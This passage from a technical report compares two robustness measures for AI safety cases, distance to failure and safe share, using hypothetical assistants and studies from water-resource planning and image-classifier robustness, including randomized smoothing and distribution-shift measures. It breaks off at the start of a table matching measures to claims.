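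*Can exploratory modeling of water scarcity vulnerabilities and robustness be scenario neutral?* (Quinn et al., 2020) tests the approach in the Upper Colorado River Basin, where hundreds of water rights holders share a limited supply. It compares four sets of scenarios. One varied conditions around recent history, one used climate projections, one used reconstructions of the distant past, and one spanned the full range of the other three. Both the ranking of users by robustness and the factors that seemed to drive shortages differed between the sets. Eos, the American Geophysical Union's news magazine, reports that the choice of factors to monitor could vary starkly. Quinn and colleagues recommend testing several competing hypotheses about the future, since nobody knows which is most plausible.

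McPhail, Maier and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of Scenario Selection on Robustness*, found more stable rankings. They used a standard hypothetical problem in which a town decides each year how much pollution to release into a lake. They evaluated 4,611 plans under 18,000 scenarios, grouped in 300 sets of 20 to 100. Some sets covered the space evenly, some clustered around four different futures, and some ran from the best to the worst conditions. They scored each plan with 11 measures of robustness, including the safe share, which is the share of scenarios with acceptable results.

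Changing the type of scenario set usually shifted the robustness values by more than 10%, but the ranking of the plans mostly stayed the same. The spread of the scenarios over the space mattered more than their number. Robustness values shifted less for economic benefit, which changes smoothly across the space, than for pollution, which jumps once the lake passes a tipping point. Safety failures often have sharp boundaries too, so the pollution results are probably the better guide for AI evaluations.

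The stable rankings may not carry over to AI. All the plans in the lake study control the same kind of pollution, so conditions that are bad for one are likely to be bad for most of the others. The two assistants fail under different conditions, which is why their order changes so easily. McPhail and colleagues describe an earlier study of airport planning in which a fixed plan did better than an adaptive one under a narrow range of future demand, and worse under a wide range. *Evaluating the sensitivity of robust water resource interventions to climate change scenarios* also found that the most robust reservoir designs in Tanzania differed in important ways depending on the group of climate scenarios used. A developer therefore can't assume from the lake study that a ranking will hold under a new sampling distribution, but the study's method of recalculating the ranking with different sets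 of scenarios is worth copying.

### Reporting results by region

An evaluator can make the choice of distribution less important by reporting the safe share separately for different parts of the space. For the assistants, the natural split is between the small square, where both variables are at most 4, and everything outside it:

| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Safe share inside the small square | 100% | 87.5% |
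| Safe share outside it | 52.4% | 100% |

A reviewer can combine these figures with any estimate of use. If a fraction w of conversations falls inside the small square, the overall safe share is w times the inside figure plus (1 − w) times the outside figure. Assistant A has the higher overall share when w is above about 79%. The parties may not agree on the exact w, but they may well agree on whether it is above 79%. This calculation works only if use is spread fairly evenly within each region, so a region where use is concentrated may need to be split further. It also doesn't apply to an attacker, who can choose to stay in the region where the system fails.

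Reporting by region changes how the evaluator should allocate tests. If the evaluator draws 300 conditions uniformly from the whole square, only about 48 will fall inside the small square. Assistant A would pass all 48, but by the exact version of the 3/n rule this shows only that its failure rate there is below about 6%. If 90% of real use falls inside the small square, that is too little evidence about the conditions that matter most. Drawing 300 conditions inside the small square would lower the limit to 1% if Assistant A passed them all, and the evaluator can draw a separate sample for the rest of the space.

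## When the two measures agree and when they rank systems differently

For some systems, the safe share determines the distance to failure, so an evaluator who has measured one can calculate the other. For others, the two measures still rank the systems in the same order. The choice of measure affects the ranking only in the remaining cases, such as that of Assistants A and B.

### When a failure rate gives the distance

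Suppose each variable varies independently around the reference case and follows a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) with standard deviation σ. Suppose also that the boundary between safe and unsafe conditions is flat, which means a straight line for two variables and a plane for three. Only movement towards the boundary can then cause a failure, and movement in that single direction follows a bell curve with the same σ. If a fraction μ of the draws fail, and μ is below one half, the distance to failure is

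r = −σ × Φ⁻¹(μ).

Φ⁻¹, the inverse normal function, turns a probability into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33, because 1% of the area under the curve lies more than 2.33 standard deviations below the middle.

*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) uses this formula to explain why image classifiers that cope with random noise still make mistakes after tiny deliberate changes. If a classifier with a flat boundary mislabels 1% of the noisy copies of an image at σ = 0.1, the nearest error is 0.1 × 2.33, or about 0.23, from the original image.

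The number of variables affects the size of the noise, even though it doesn't appear in the formula. With n variables, a typical draw lands about σ√n from the original. This distance is 0.17 for three variables and 5.54 for the 3,072 colour values in a CIFAR-10 photograph. In the photograph, typical noise is about 24 times as far from the original as the nearest error is. Random noise is spread over 3,072 directions, so very little of it is in the direction that leads to that error, whereas an attacker can move entirely in that direction.

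Assistant A has a flat boundary, at a length of 6, and Assistant B does not. Suppose conditions vary in a bell curve around (2, 2), and ignore the edges of the square:

| Spread (σ) | A's failure rate | B's failure rate | Distance the formula gives for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.003% | 9.3% | 1.3 |
| 2 | 2.3% | 5.7% | 3.2 |
| 3 | 9.1% | 3.1% | 5.6 |
| 4 | 15.9% | 1.8% | 8.4 |

For A, the formula gives the correct distance of 4 in every row. For B, it always overestimates the distance, which is actually 1. B fails only inside a small rectangle, so its failure rate is lower than it would be if B failed everywhere beyond a distance of 1.

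Both measures rank A as more robust until σ reaches about 2.4, after which they rank the systems differently. When conditions stay close to the reference case, most failing draws land near the closest failures, so the failure rate depends mainly on how far those failures are from the reference case. As the spread widens, the size of the failure set matters more.

### How flat the boundaries of real classifiers are

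Ford and colleagues tested the formula on several image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. For each test image, they found the noise level at which the classifier mislabelled 1% of noisy copies, then searched for the nearest error. For most images, the two measurements came close to the relationship the formula predicts, although the search gives only an upper bound on the distance to the nearest error.

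They also compared two ways of making a classifier more robust. Noise training adds random noise to the training images, while adversarial training adds changes chosen to cause mistakes. On average, both methods increased the amount of noise the classifiers could tolerate and the distance to the nearest error found, but noise training increased the tolerance more and adversarial training increased the distance more.

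The formula can still miss a nearby failure, because it uses the rate of one kind of error and a different kind may lie closer. When the researchers added noise at σ = 0.08 to a photograph of a panda, an ImageNet classifier labelled 0.1% of the copies "miniature poodle". From that rate, the formula estimates that the nearest such error is 0.246 away, and a search found one at 0.189. But a search for any wrong label found "indri", a kind of lemur, at only 0.024.

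The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, a theorem from 1975, limits how far a typical noisy image can be from an error, whatever the shape of the failure set. Among all failure sets with the same failure rate under bell-curve noise, a set that fills one side of a flat boundary has the fewest other draws within any given distance. So if a classifier fails on a fraction μ of noisy images, at least half of the noisy images lie within −σ × Φ⁻¹(μ) of an error. With a failure rate of 1% at σ = 0.1, that distance is again 0.23 for any classifier.

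The theorem concerns the distance from typical noisy images to the nearest error, and the original image may be much further from one. For example, a classifier for CIFAR-10 photographs that errs on every image more than 5.71 away from the original, and on no others, fails on about 1% of noisy copies at σ = 0.1. Most of those noisy copies lie within 0.23 of an error. Unless the error boundary is flat, a failure rate doesn't determine the distance from the reference case to the nearest error, which may be longer or shorter than the formula suggests.

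Ford and colleagues found that the five classifiers they measured were already close to the theorem's limit, so their errors could not move much further from noisy images without becoming rarer. Keeping errors more than 5 units away from typical noisy images at σ = 0.6 requires a failure rate below one in a million billion. By the 3/n rule, showing this by sampling would take about 3 million billion tests without a failure.

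One classifier in the study reversed the ranking. It labels handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard set of images, and adversarial training had made it more robust to small changes. Its accuracy under most kinds of random noise was nevertheless worse than that of an ordinary classifier:

| Change to the image | Ordinary classifier | Adversarially trained classifier |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.2% | 98.4% |
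| Gaussian noise on every pixel | 96.9% | 78.2% |
| "Pepper" noise on some pixels | 81.4% | 27.5% |
| Noise along the 100 main directions in which digits vary | 63.3% | 47.1% |
| Random shifts of pixels | 89.5% | 93.2% |

The likely reason is that the adversarially trained classifier treats each pixel as black or white. This cancels any small change, but larger noise can push many pixels to the wrong side of the threshold. Like Assistant A's failures, the classifier's failures are far from the reference case but cover much of the space.

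Even when the two measures agree under noise, they may disagree under other conditions. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training raised average accuracy across a range of image distortions from 76.3% to 80.9%. But it lowered accuracy from 85.7% to 55.3% under the strongest change in contrast, and from 76.6% to 44.2% in the thickest fog.

Ford and colleagues suggest using noise to check claims about distance. Several published defences seemed to protect ImageNet classifiers from small changes, but other researchers later showed that they only made errors harder for the usual search methods to find. None of these defences improved accuracy under Gaussian noise. If a system's measured distance rises while its failure rate under noise stays the same, an evaluator should try a different search before believing the new distance. The improvement may still be real, as the MNIST classifier shows.

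### Randomized smoothing

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, used the link between noise and distance to give a guarantee. Randomized smoothing builds a new classifier from an existing one:

1. Make many noisy copies of the input and run the original classifier on each.
2. Return the most common answer.
3. Calculate a lower confidence bound, p, on the probability that a noisy copy gets this answer.
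4. If p is above one half, guarantee that the new classifier's answer stays the same within a distance of σ × Φ⁻¹(p).

A small change to the input shifts all its noisy copies by the same amount. This moves the most copies across the original classifier's boundary when the boundary is flat and perpendicular to the shift. The formula covers that worst case, so the guarantee holds for a boundary of any shape.

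The guarantee applies only to the new classifier. Suppose an image classifier uses two measurements and makes errors in the same small rectangle as Assistant B. With noise of σ = 2, it answers correctly for 94.3% of noisy copies of the reference case, which guarantees the new classifier's answer out to a distance of 3.2. The original classifier still fails at a distance of 1, where the new one answers correctly because correct answers from the surrounding area outvote the errors in the rectangle. A developer who cites the guarantee in a safety case must therefore deploy the new classifier.

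Cohen and colleagues produced an ImageNet classifier that gave the correct answer with a guaranteed radius of 0.5 for 49% of test images. At the time, no other method with guarantees had worked at that scale. The radius is a straight-line distance, so tiny changes across the whole image can add up to 0.5. In a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, changing every colour value by 0.0013, about a third of one step on the usual 0 to 255 scale, reaches the limit.

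The guarantee also needs many samples. If every noisy copy gets the same answer, the guaranteed radius at σ = 0.1 and 95% confidence is:

| Noisy copies | Guaranteed radius |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.19 |
| 1,000 | 0.27 |
| 10,000 | 0.34 |
| 100,000 | 0.40 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.45 |

Multiplying the number of copies by ten thousand less than triples the radius. A larger σ would also increase the radius, but the original classifier would then have to classify noisier inputs. Among the ImageNet classifiers that Ford and colleagues trained on noise, accuracy on noisy test images fell from 73.9% at σ = 0.1 to 54.0% at σ = 0.8.

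Standard randomized smoothing certifies only a ball, which allows the same distance in every direction. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes new versions that certify regions of other shapes, as well as a series of negative results about the method. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) applies smoothing to models that handle both images and text, and analyses how the number of samples affects the certified radius.

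*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) describes two remaining practical problems with randomized smoothing. First, the original classifier usually needs special training on noisy images, which takes more computation and lowers its accuracy on clean ones, so it is hard to certify a model as it stands. Second, computing the answer and the radius requires many runs of the model. The paper proposes a method intended to reduce both problems.

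### Ben-Haim's proxy theorem

Info-gap has its own theorem about when distance and probability agree. Ben-Haim, in *When is Non-Probabilistic Robustness a Good Probabilistic Bet?*, proves that a ranking by info-gap robustness matches a ranking by probability of success under three main conditions:

1. The outcome depends on a single uncertain number.
2. As that number increases, the loss never falls, or else it never rises.
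3. The info-gap sets and the true probability distribution are "coherent".

Suppose losses rise with the uncertain number. For each option, let g be the largest value at which the option still meets its requirement, and let q* be the largest value in the info-gap set at a given horizon. The sets and the probability distribution are coherent if the option for which the number is more likely to stay at or below g also has the larger gap, g − q*. This condition must hold at the horizons equal to the two options' robustness. It can fail if, for example, switching options makes the true distribution narrower but the info-gap sets wider. If neither the distribution nor the sets depend on the option, they are always coherent.

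Suppose the developer improves Assistant A so that it fails above a length of 7 instead of 6. Only length matters, and longer conversations are never safer. The third condition also holds, because the same conversations reach both versions and distance has the same meaning for both. The new version has a distance of 5 instead of 4, and it is safe at least as often as the old one whatever the distribution of lengths, so the developer can conclude that it is better without knowing that distribution.

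Flat boundaries under Gaussian noise also meet the conditions, because whether the noise crosses a system's boundary depends only on how far it moves towards that boundary. This distance has the same distribution in every direction.

The theorem doesn't cover a comparison of A and B, because B's failures depend on two variables and a longer conversation isn't always worse for B, which fails at a length of 3.5 but works at 5. Ben-Haim explains in an appendix that the rankings can differ in such cases because each option may be safe under some conditions where the other fails. Which one is safe more often then depends on the probability distribution. A is safe throughout B's failure rectangle, and B is safe in every conversation longer than 6. B therefore has the higher safe share only if conversations longer than 6 are more common than conversations in the rectangle.

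Ben-Haim argues that the first condition is less restrictive than it looks, because analysts can often combine several uncertain quantities into one. For instance, an investor with many assets may care only about their total payoff. An evaluator could likewise score each condition by how close it brings an assistant to failure. But A and B would need different scores with different distributions, so coherence would no longer be automatic, and checking it would require some knowledge of how often conditions occur.

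Ben-Haim also asks how someone could choose coherent sets without knowing the distribution. He answers that animals or firms that happen to use coherent sets survive more often, so their methods spread by selection. This may help explain why animals forage as they do, but it gives little support to a safety case, because a developer releases few systems and can't rely on fatal mistakes to weed out bad methods.

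For systems that either pass or fail, a simpler test is enough. If system A fails only under conditions where system B also fails, then A's distance to failure is at least as great as B's from every reference case, and A's safe share is at least as high as B's under every sampling distribution. This test works with any number of variables.

### Info-gap and a global share in Sussex

In *Comparison of Robust Optimization and Info-Gap Methods for Water Resource Management*, Roach, Kapelan and colleagues (2016) compared info-gap with a global share for Sussex North, a water supply zone in south-east England under serious water stress. They combined 72 river-flow scenarios with 4 demand scenarios to get 288 possible futures over 50 years.

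Each plan was a schedule of new supplies, such as a reservoir or a scheme to re-use treated wastewater. The researchers defined the risk of a shortage as the fraction of days with a deficit multiplied by the total volume of the deficits. A plan passed a scenario if this risk was no higher than over the previous 50 years. In that period, the existing system had deficits on 20 of 18,263 days, totalling 388 million litres, which set the limit at 0.425.

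The researchers' global measure was the percentage of the 288 scenarios that a plan passed. They searched for cheap plans with high scores using an algorithm that repeatedly altered the best plans, a method they call robust optimisation.

For the info-gap analysis, the researchers ranked the scenarios by severity and started from the middle of the ranking. They then moved outwards to neighbouring scenarios for as long as the plan passed them. A plan's score was the number of scenarios it passed in this search, also expressed as a percentage of the 288 scenarios. They scored 28,000 randomly generated plans this way.

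The info-gap plans cost more than the global method's plans at every level of robustness. Reaching a score of 2% cost more than £60 million, because several difficult scenarios lay close to the starting point. No plan scoring between 20% and 60% was among the best trade-offs between cost and robustness. Above 60%, the info-gap plans often included a large new reservoir early, while the global method's plans usually started with the cheaper waste-water scheme and added smaller sources later.

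Roach and colleagues attribute much of the difference to "blocking". Suppose two neighbouring scenarios have similar shortages overall, but the one ranked as milder has its worst shortage early. A cheap plan that adds water late fails the milder scenario, so the info-gap analysis stops before reaching the more severe one, which the plan would have passed. The global measure counts that pass, whereas info-gap favours a more expensive plan that passes both.

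The higher cost under info-gap was nearly inevitable. A plan's info-gap score counts only the passing scenarios that the analysis can reach, so it can never exceed the plan's global score. Any plan that meets a 70% target under info-gap therefore also meets it under the global measure. If both methods choose from the same plans, the cheapest plan that meets the target globally can't cost more than the cheapest that meets it under info-gap. The size of the cost difference and the choice of different supplies are more informative.

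The study also doesn't cleanly test distance against share, because its info-gap score measures an area, and the analysis can go around a failure if a neighbouring route stays open. Applied to the two assistants from (2, 2), this score would give A 60% and B 98%, the same as their safe shares under uniform sampling. B's failures are surrounded by safe cases, so the analysis would go around them and the score would not reflect the failure only 1 unit away.

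Roach and colleagues also moved the starting point, using scenarios of low, middle and high severity. This made little difference to the best plans above 50% robustness because, they explain, a large safe area contains all three starting points. Below that level, the mild starting point led to cheaper plans. The result doesn't show that the choice of reference case is unimportant for distance to failure, since the distances measured from those points could still differ. In the earlier example, moving the reference case to (5, 5) cut A's distance from 4 to 1, but it would leave A's area score at 60%.

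A second complication is that the global method searched for good plans, while info-gap had to choose from random ones. In Sussex, this mattered less than the researchers expected, probably because there were few supplies to choose from. It mattered more in an earlier study of Bristol's water supply, *Comparison of info-gap and robust optimisation methods for integrated water resource management* (Roach, Kapelan and Ledbetter, 2015). That study used 1,986 scenarios and also found info-gap plans more expensive at most levels of robustness. The cost difference widened around 90% robustness because the search found a group of good plans that weren't on the info-gap list. Above 95%, the costs converged, because a plan that passes almost every scenario has few failures left to block the info-gap analysis.

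### What other comparisons measured

In *Robust Climate Policies Under Uncertainty*, Hall, Lempert and colleagues (2012) compared info-gap with robust decision making, a method for finding strategies that perform well across many plausible futures. They applied both to paths for greenhouse gas emissions, given that the climate might respond abruptly beyond some threshold. According to Roach and colleagues, the two methods led to different policy choices. Because the study compared whole decision methods, this difference can't be attributed to the measure of robustness alone.

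Herman, Reed and colleagues (2015), in *How Should Robustness Be Defined for Water Systems Planning under Change?*, come closer to a direct comparison. They classify methods, including info-gap, by how each generates options and samples conditions, among other features. They also compare four robustness measures. Two are based on regret, which here means how far a plan falls short of a benchmark, such as the best plan for the same scenario. The other two are based on whether a plan meets its requirements.

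In *Robustness Metrics*, McPhail, Maier and colleagues (2018) cite this study for both the share of acceptable scenarios and the info-gap radius. They report that the choice of measure could significantly affect which plan ranked best, although the two regret measures tended to agree.

McPhail and colleagues compared 11 measures but excluded info-gap and other radius measures. Like Sniedovich, they object that a radius is only a local measure, and they add that it assumes uncertainty grows at the same rate for every factor. Their results therefore can't show how often the distance and share measures disagree.

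They do show how much agreement can vary from one problem to another. The researchers studied 72 plans for Adelaide's water supply, 19 policies for operating Lake Como in Italy, and 11 flood-protection policies for a hypothetical Dutch river. For each pair of measures, they calculated the percentage of pairs of options that both measures put in the same order. For a plan's worst result and its average result, the agreement was:

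| Case | Outcome | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Adelaide | Water supply | 41% |
| Lake Como | Flooding | 95% |
| Lake Como | Irrigation | 90% |
| Dutch river | Flood damage | 98% |
| Dutch river | Casualties | 100% |

In Adelaide, the two measures agreed on which of two options was better less than half the time. McPhail and colleagues explain that agreement depends on how similar the two calculations are and on how consistently one option outperforms the other. If one option does better in every scenario, all the measures they consider rank it higher. A similar test for pass-or-fail systems is whether one system fails only where the other does too.

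An evaluator can look for this pattern by running both assistants under the same conditions and counting the conditions in which only one fails. In 300 uniform draws from the square, A alone would fail about 120 times and B alone about 6 times. Because each assistant fails in some conditions where the other works, the ranking may depend on the measure.

If the sample contained no case where B failed and A didn't, the evaluator still couldn't assume that the two measures agree. After 300 draws, by the 3/n rule, such cases could make up as much as 1% of the space. A region that small would barely change B's safe share, but if it lay close to the reference case, B could rank below A by distance.

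## Measures that combine distance and share

An evaluator can account for both how close failures are and how common they are by fixing a distance and finding the share of inputs within that distance that cause failures. Researchers have proposed several such measures, some starting from a single input and others from a dataset or an estimate of how people use the system.

### Perturbations around one input

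Probabilistic robustness is the fraction of perturbations within a neighbourhood of one input that leave the system's behaviour acceptable. For a reference case c₀ and a radius γ,

PR(c₀, γ) = P(c ∉ F), with c drawn at random from the conditions within γ of c₀.

Suppose the draws are uniform and distance is the largest single difference. Around (2, 2), the two assistants then score as follows:

| Radius | Assistant A | Assistant B |
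|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 100% | 87.5% |
| 4 | 100% | 94.4% |
| 6 | 75% | 96.9% |
| 8 | 60% | 98% |

Each score falls below 100% once the radius exceeds the distance to failure. At a radius of 8 the neighbourhood is the whole square, so the score equals the safe share under uniform sampling. A curve of the score against the radius therefore gives both simpler measures, and it shows that the ranking reverses at a radius of about 4.3. A score at a single radius omits this information and can make a system look better than it is. B's score, for example, rises from 87.5% to 98% only because a wider neighbourhood includes more safe conditions.

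Zhao contrasts this measure with worst-case robustness, which can mean whether any perturbation within the radius causes a failure, how far away the nearest such perturbation is, or which perturbation does the most damage. Zhao argues that worst-case measures suit security, where an attacker looks for the worst perturbation, but that safety in benign settings only requires keeping the risk below an acceptable threshold. An assistant that reads untrusted text faces both situations. At a radius of 2, random variation makes Assistant B fail 12.5% of the time, but an attacker who controls the conditions can make it fail every time.

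The score also depends on how the evaluator draws the perturbations. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness*, object that evaluators rarely know the true distribution. Their measure is the lowest probabilistic robustness over a set of possible distributions. They prove that it lies between the worst-case score and the score under any one distribution in the set. If the set has no restrictions, the measure equals the worst-case score, because a distribution can then put all its weight on one harmful perturbation.

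To estimate the measure, they train a flexible noise generator to cause as many errors as possible. On CIFAR-10 photographs, with each colour value allowed to change by up to 16/255, these are the percentages of correctly classified images that stayed correct:

| Classifier | Uniform noise | Most harmful noise found | Strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 97.2% | 76.3% | 0% |
| WideResNet50 | 96.3% | 81.3% | 0.01% |
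| ResNet50 | 94.9% | 86.8% | 0% |
| VGG16 | 93.4% | 74.5% | 0% |

ResNet18 ranks first under uniform noise but third under the most harmful noise found, so an evaluator who assumed uniform noise could have picked the wrong classifier.

The estimates are probably too high. In theory, letting the noise depend on the image can only lower the minimum. But in one comparison on ResNet18, the generator lowered the estimate to 73.3% with noise that ignored the image and only to 84.2% with noise that depended on it, so the search clearly missed worse distributions. This kind of search can show that a system is fragile but not that it is robust, as is also true of a search for the nearest failure.

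Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026), in *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, describe probabilistic robustness as generally intractable to compute directly, and instead train classifiers to raise a lower bound on it. The bound contains constants they can't compute, so it can guide training but doesn't give an evaluator a figure to report.

Researchers often call an input robust if at most a fraction κ of its perturbations cause errors, and then report the percentage of inputs that qualify. Mu and Lim point out that no finite sample can settle whether an input qualifies, so the evaluator must choose a confidence level and justify both that level and κ. The measure also requires many tests. In Mu and Lim's example, 2 of 30 perturbations cause errors, which gives no evidence that the failure rate is 1% or less. Showing such a rate takes 299 tests without an error, and the evaluator has to repeat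 them for every input.

### Averages over a dataset

Mu and Lim's alternative, "tower robustness", is the probability that the system answers correctly when the evaluator picks a random input and then a random perturbation near it. This is the average of the local success rates over all inputs, and it has no threshold.

They derive upper and lower bounds on this average from the percentage of inputs that pass the threshold test, but the bounds can be very wide. If 90% of inputs pass with κ at 1% and a significance level of 5%, the formulas put tower robustness between 80% and 99.9%. A simpler method is to draw one perturbation for each of 300 random inputs and count the errors. As before, 6 errors would give an interval from 95.7% to 99.3%. This works because tower robustness is a safe share, measured over a slightly blurred version of the original input distribution.

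Two systems can both withstand 99% of perturbations on average, even if one fails for 1% of the perturbations around every input and the other fails for all the perturbations around 1% of inputs. Li and colleagues distinguish such cases with a "cumulative robustness curve", which plots the percentage of inputs whose local failure rate stays within a threshold. Lowering the threshold from 2% to 0.5% reduces the first system's score from 100% to zero, while the second system's score stays at 99%. Plain sampling would require too many tests to measure such small local failure rates, so Li and colleagues estimate the rates partly from how close each perturbed input comes to changing the classifier's answer.

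In practice, the "random inputs" come from a dataset, so the average leaves out any region the dataset doesn't cover. Suppose an evaluator has records of 90 conversations at (2, 2) and 10 at (8, 2), and tests perturbations of up to 1 unit around each. Assistant A never fails around the first group and always fails around the second, so it averages 90%. If the records come from an older product that ended conversations at a length of 6, the second group is missing and A averages 100%. Testing more perturbations around the remaining records would not reveal the failures. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) explains that local results certify a model only at a fixed set of points. The worst result among those points can also be better than the worst result overall.

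Having few test examples of a subgroup also causes errors. *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?* (2023) found that real test data can, by chance, severely overestimate or underestimate a model's performance on a subgroup. Adding synthetic test data brought the worst estimates closer to the truth. This helps when a dataset has a few examples of a group, but a generator trained on the dataset has little information about groups that are missing from it.

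### The cell method

An evaluator can also cover the space systematically and use the dataset only to decide how much each part counts. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, do this for classifiers in four steps:

1. Divide the input space into cells small enough that all inputs in a cell have the same correct answer.
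2. Estimate the operational profile from a dataset, which gives each cell its share of real use, wᵢ.
3. Sample inputs within each cell to estimate its failure rate, λᵢ.
4. Multiply each failure rate by the cell's share of use and add up the results: λ = Σ wᵢλᵢ.

For the two assistants, three cells are enough to show the calculation:

| Conversation length | Share of use | A's failure rate | B's failure rate |
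|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3 | 75% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 to 6 | 24% | 0% | 6.7% |
| 6 to 10 | 1% | 100% | 0% |
| Weighted total | | 1% | 1.6% |

B's failures fill 2 of the middle cell's 30 units of area, or 6.7%, and 24% of that is 1.6%. If each cell were weighted by its area instead, the totals would be 40% for A and 2% for B, the same as under uniform sampling.

Both kinds of input can be wrong. If 2% of conversations are actually longer than 6, A's failure rate doubles. B's figure assumes that use is spread evenly within the middle cell. If all use in that cell fell inside B's failure rectangle, B would fail in 24% of conversations. Smaller cells reduce the error from this assumption but require more tests.

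Dong and colleagues first tried the method on a classifier of points in a square, dividing the square into 62,500 cells. The weighted failure rate was 0.49%, against 0.30% with every cell counted equally, because the errors lay near the boundary between the classes, where the data were dense. Their 97.5% upper bound, 0.4899%, is suspiciously close to the estimate. Applying their formula to the variance they report gives about 0.9%. They may have used the variance where the formula needs its square root, or labelled a standard deviation as a variance.

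The classifier's ordinary test error was higher, at 1.8%. One reason may be that the method takes the classifier's most common answer as correct in cells that contain no data, so it counts no errors for a classifier that is wrong throughout an empty cell. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that this is a strong assumption if such regions exist, and suggest paying people to label examples from them.

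The method's main limit is that the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of variables. With 250 divisions per variable, two variables give 62,500 cells, but 20 give about 10⁴⁸. For images, Dong and colleagues therefore compress each picture into a few numbers, estimate the operational profile from those, and test only a sample of cells around pictures in the dataset. Because this skips regions with no pictures, the cell method becomes a weighted average over the dataset and has the same gaps as the dataset.

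Dong and colleagues describe the method as drawing pictures at random from the dataset and weighting each by how common its region is. If the dataset already reflects real use, this counts common conditions twice, and equal weights would be correct instead. With the three cells above, the double counting would give Assistant A a failure rate of 0.016% instead of 1%.

They applied the image version to a simulated underwater vehicle that had to recognise six objects in a tank, including a pipe and a docking cage. Adversarial training lowered the estimated failure rate. In a test on a real ground vehicle that recognised five traffic signs, adversarial training cut the detector's average precision from 0.98 to about 0.81. A test of perturbations alone could have missed this loss of ordinary performance, and they warn that a loss this large can outweigh the gain in robustness.

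Dong and colleagues list further assumptions that are hard to justify in practice. One is that the dataset represents real use, although developers often collect equal numbers of examples from each category. Another is that errors in the different estimates are independent. The case studies cover only classification, not functions such as locating the vehicle or tracking objects.

### Shifts in how people use the system

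Weighting by use makes the result depend on an estimate of use. An evaluator can allow for errors in it by treating the estimated usage distribution, D̂, as a reference case and finding the worst safe share within a given distance ρ of it:

S(ρ) = min { P(c ∉ F) with c drawn from D : d(D, D̂) ≤ ρ }.

*Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification* (Simeone, 2026) describes two common choices for the distance d. The simpler one, total variation, is the fraction of use that has to move to turn one distribution into the other.

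When usage is weighted so that 90% of conversations fall where both variables are at most 4, Assistant A's safe share is 95.2% and B's is 88.75%. If 10% of use then shifts to the worst conditions for each assistant, A's safe share drops to 85.2% because conversations that used to be short grow longer than 6. B's drops to 78.75% because conversations move into its failure rectangle.

A and B both lose exactly 10 points, as would any system that fails under some condition and has enough safe use to lose. Total variation therefore adds a safety margin but doesn't change the ranking of A and B. It also penalizes systems with rare failures heavily, because it allows 10% of all use to shift to a single condition.

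The other distance, Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, averages the logarithm of the ratio between the new and the estimated probabilities, weighted by the new ones. It makes large increases in very rare conditions expensive. With a radius of 0.041, chosen so that B again loses 10 points, the results are:

| System | Estimated safe share | Worst case, total variation of 10% | Worst case, KL divergence of 0.041 |
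|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant A | 95.2% | 85.2% | 88.0% |
| Assistant B | 88.75% | 78.75% | 78.75% |
| Fails once in a million conversations | 99.9999% | 90.0% | 99.5% |

This version of KL divergence gives more favorable figures for A and for the third system, but it can't move any use to conditions that have zero probability in the estimate. If the records contain no conversations longer than 6, A's safe share stays at 100% whatever the radius, whereas total variation would lower it to 90%.

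The result also depends on which variables may shift. *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift* (2020) illustrates this by searching for the worst subsample of the test data. Suppose the developer is confident about how long conversations will be but not about how much untrusted text they will contain, so only the amount of untrusted text may shift. A then stays at 95.2%, because its failures depend only on length. B can still fall to 78.75%, because enough conversations already have a length between 3 and 4. Ruling out some shifts makes the measure much more informative, but the developer needs evidence that those shifts can't happen.

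*Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (2024) uses a related measure that is easier to explain to a reviewer. It estimates how a finished model performs on the worst-served group above a minimum size. If the group must make up at least half of all use and can consist of any conversations, its failure rate is at most double the overall rate, which gives 9.5% for A and 22.5% for B.

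Sample size can help to set the radius. Simeone gives a formula for total variation: with m possible conditions and n independent records, the true distribution lies within

ρ = √((m ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

of the recorded frequencies with probability at least 1 − δ. If the evaluator divides the square into 100 cells, about 3,600 records are enough for a radius of 10% with 95% confidence. With four variables and 10,000 cells, it takes about 347,000. A larger radius is more likely to include the truth, but it gives a weaker guarantee. The formula covers only the luck of the draw in the records. It doesn't cover later changes in use, or attackers, who could make up more than 10% of use.

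The evaluator can also work in reverse and find the smallest shift in use that would make performance unacceptable. Namkoong, Ma and Glynn (2022) call this the system's "stability" in *Minimax Optimal Estimation of Stability Under Distribution Shift*. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) describes such measures as more intuitive because the evaluator doesn't have to choose a radius in advance. If the required safe share is 85%, A can tolerate a shift of 10.2% of use and B only 3.75%. Namkoong and colleagues also prove that shifts causing larger deteriorations in performance are statistically harder to measure.

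Most of these methods change how often conditions occur, but not the conditions themselves. *Stability Evaluation via Distributional Perturbation Analysis* (2024) can both alter and reweight data points until the model's average loss reaches a set limit. The evaluator must then decide how much a change to an input should count relative to a change in its frequency, which is the problem of choosing units again.

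Stability measures the distance to failure from a usage distribution instead of a single condition, so Sniedovich's objection to poor estimates applies to it too. If 20% of real conversations turn out to be longer than 6, A's safe share is already down to 80%, and its apparent tolerance of 10.2% was measured from the wrong usage distribution.

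## Matching the measure to the claim in a safety case

A distance or a safe share can be strong evidence for one claim and almost none for another. For example, Assistant A's distance to failure of 4 is good evidence that A can cope with conversations somewhat longer than the developer expected, but it is no evidence about how many conversations will be longer than 6.

### Six claims and what supports them

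| Claim | Evidence that supports it | What else must be true | Misreading to expect |
|---|---|---|---|
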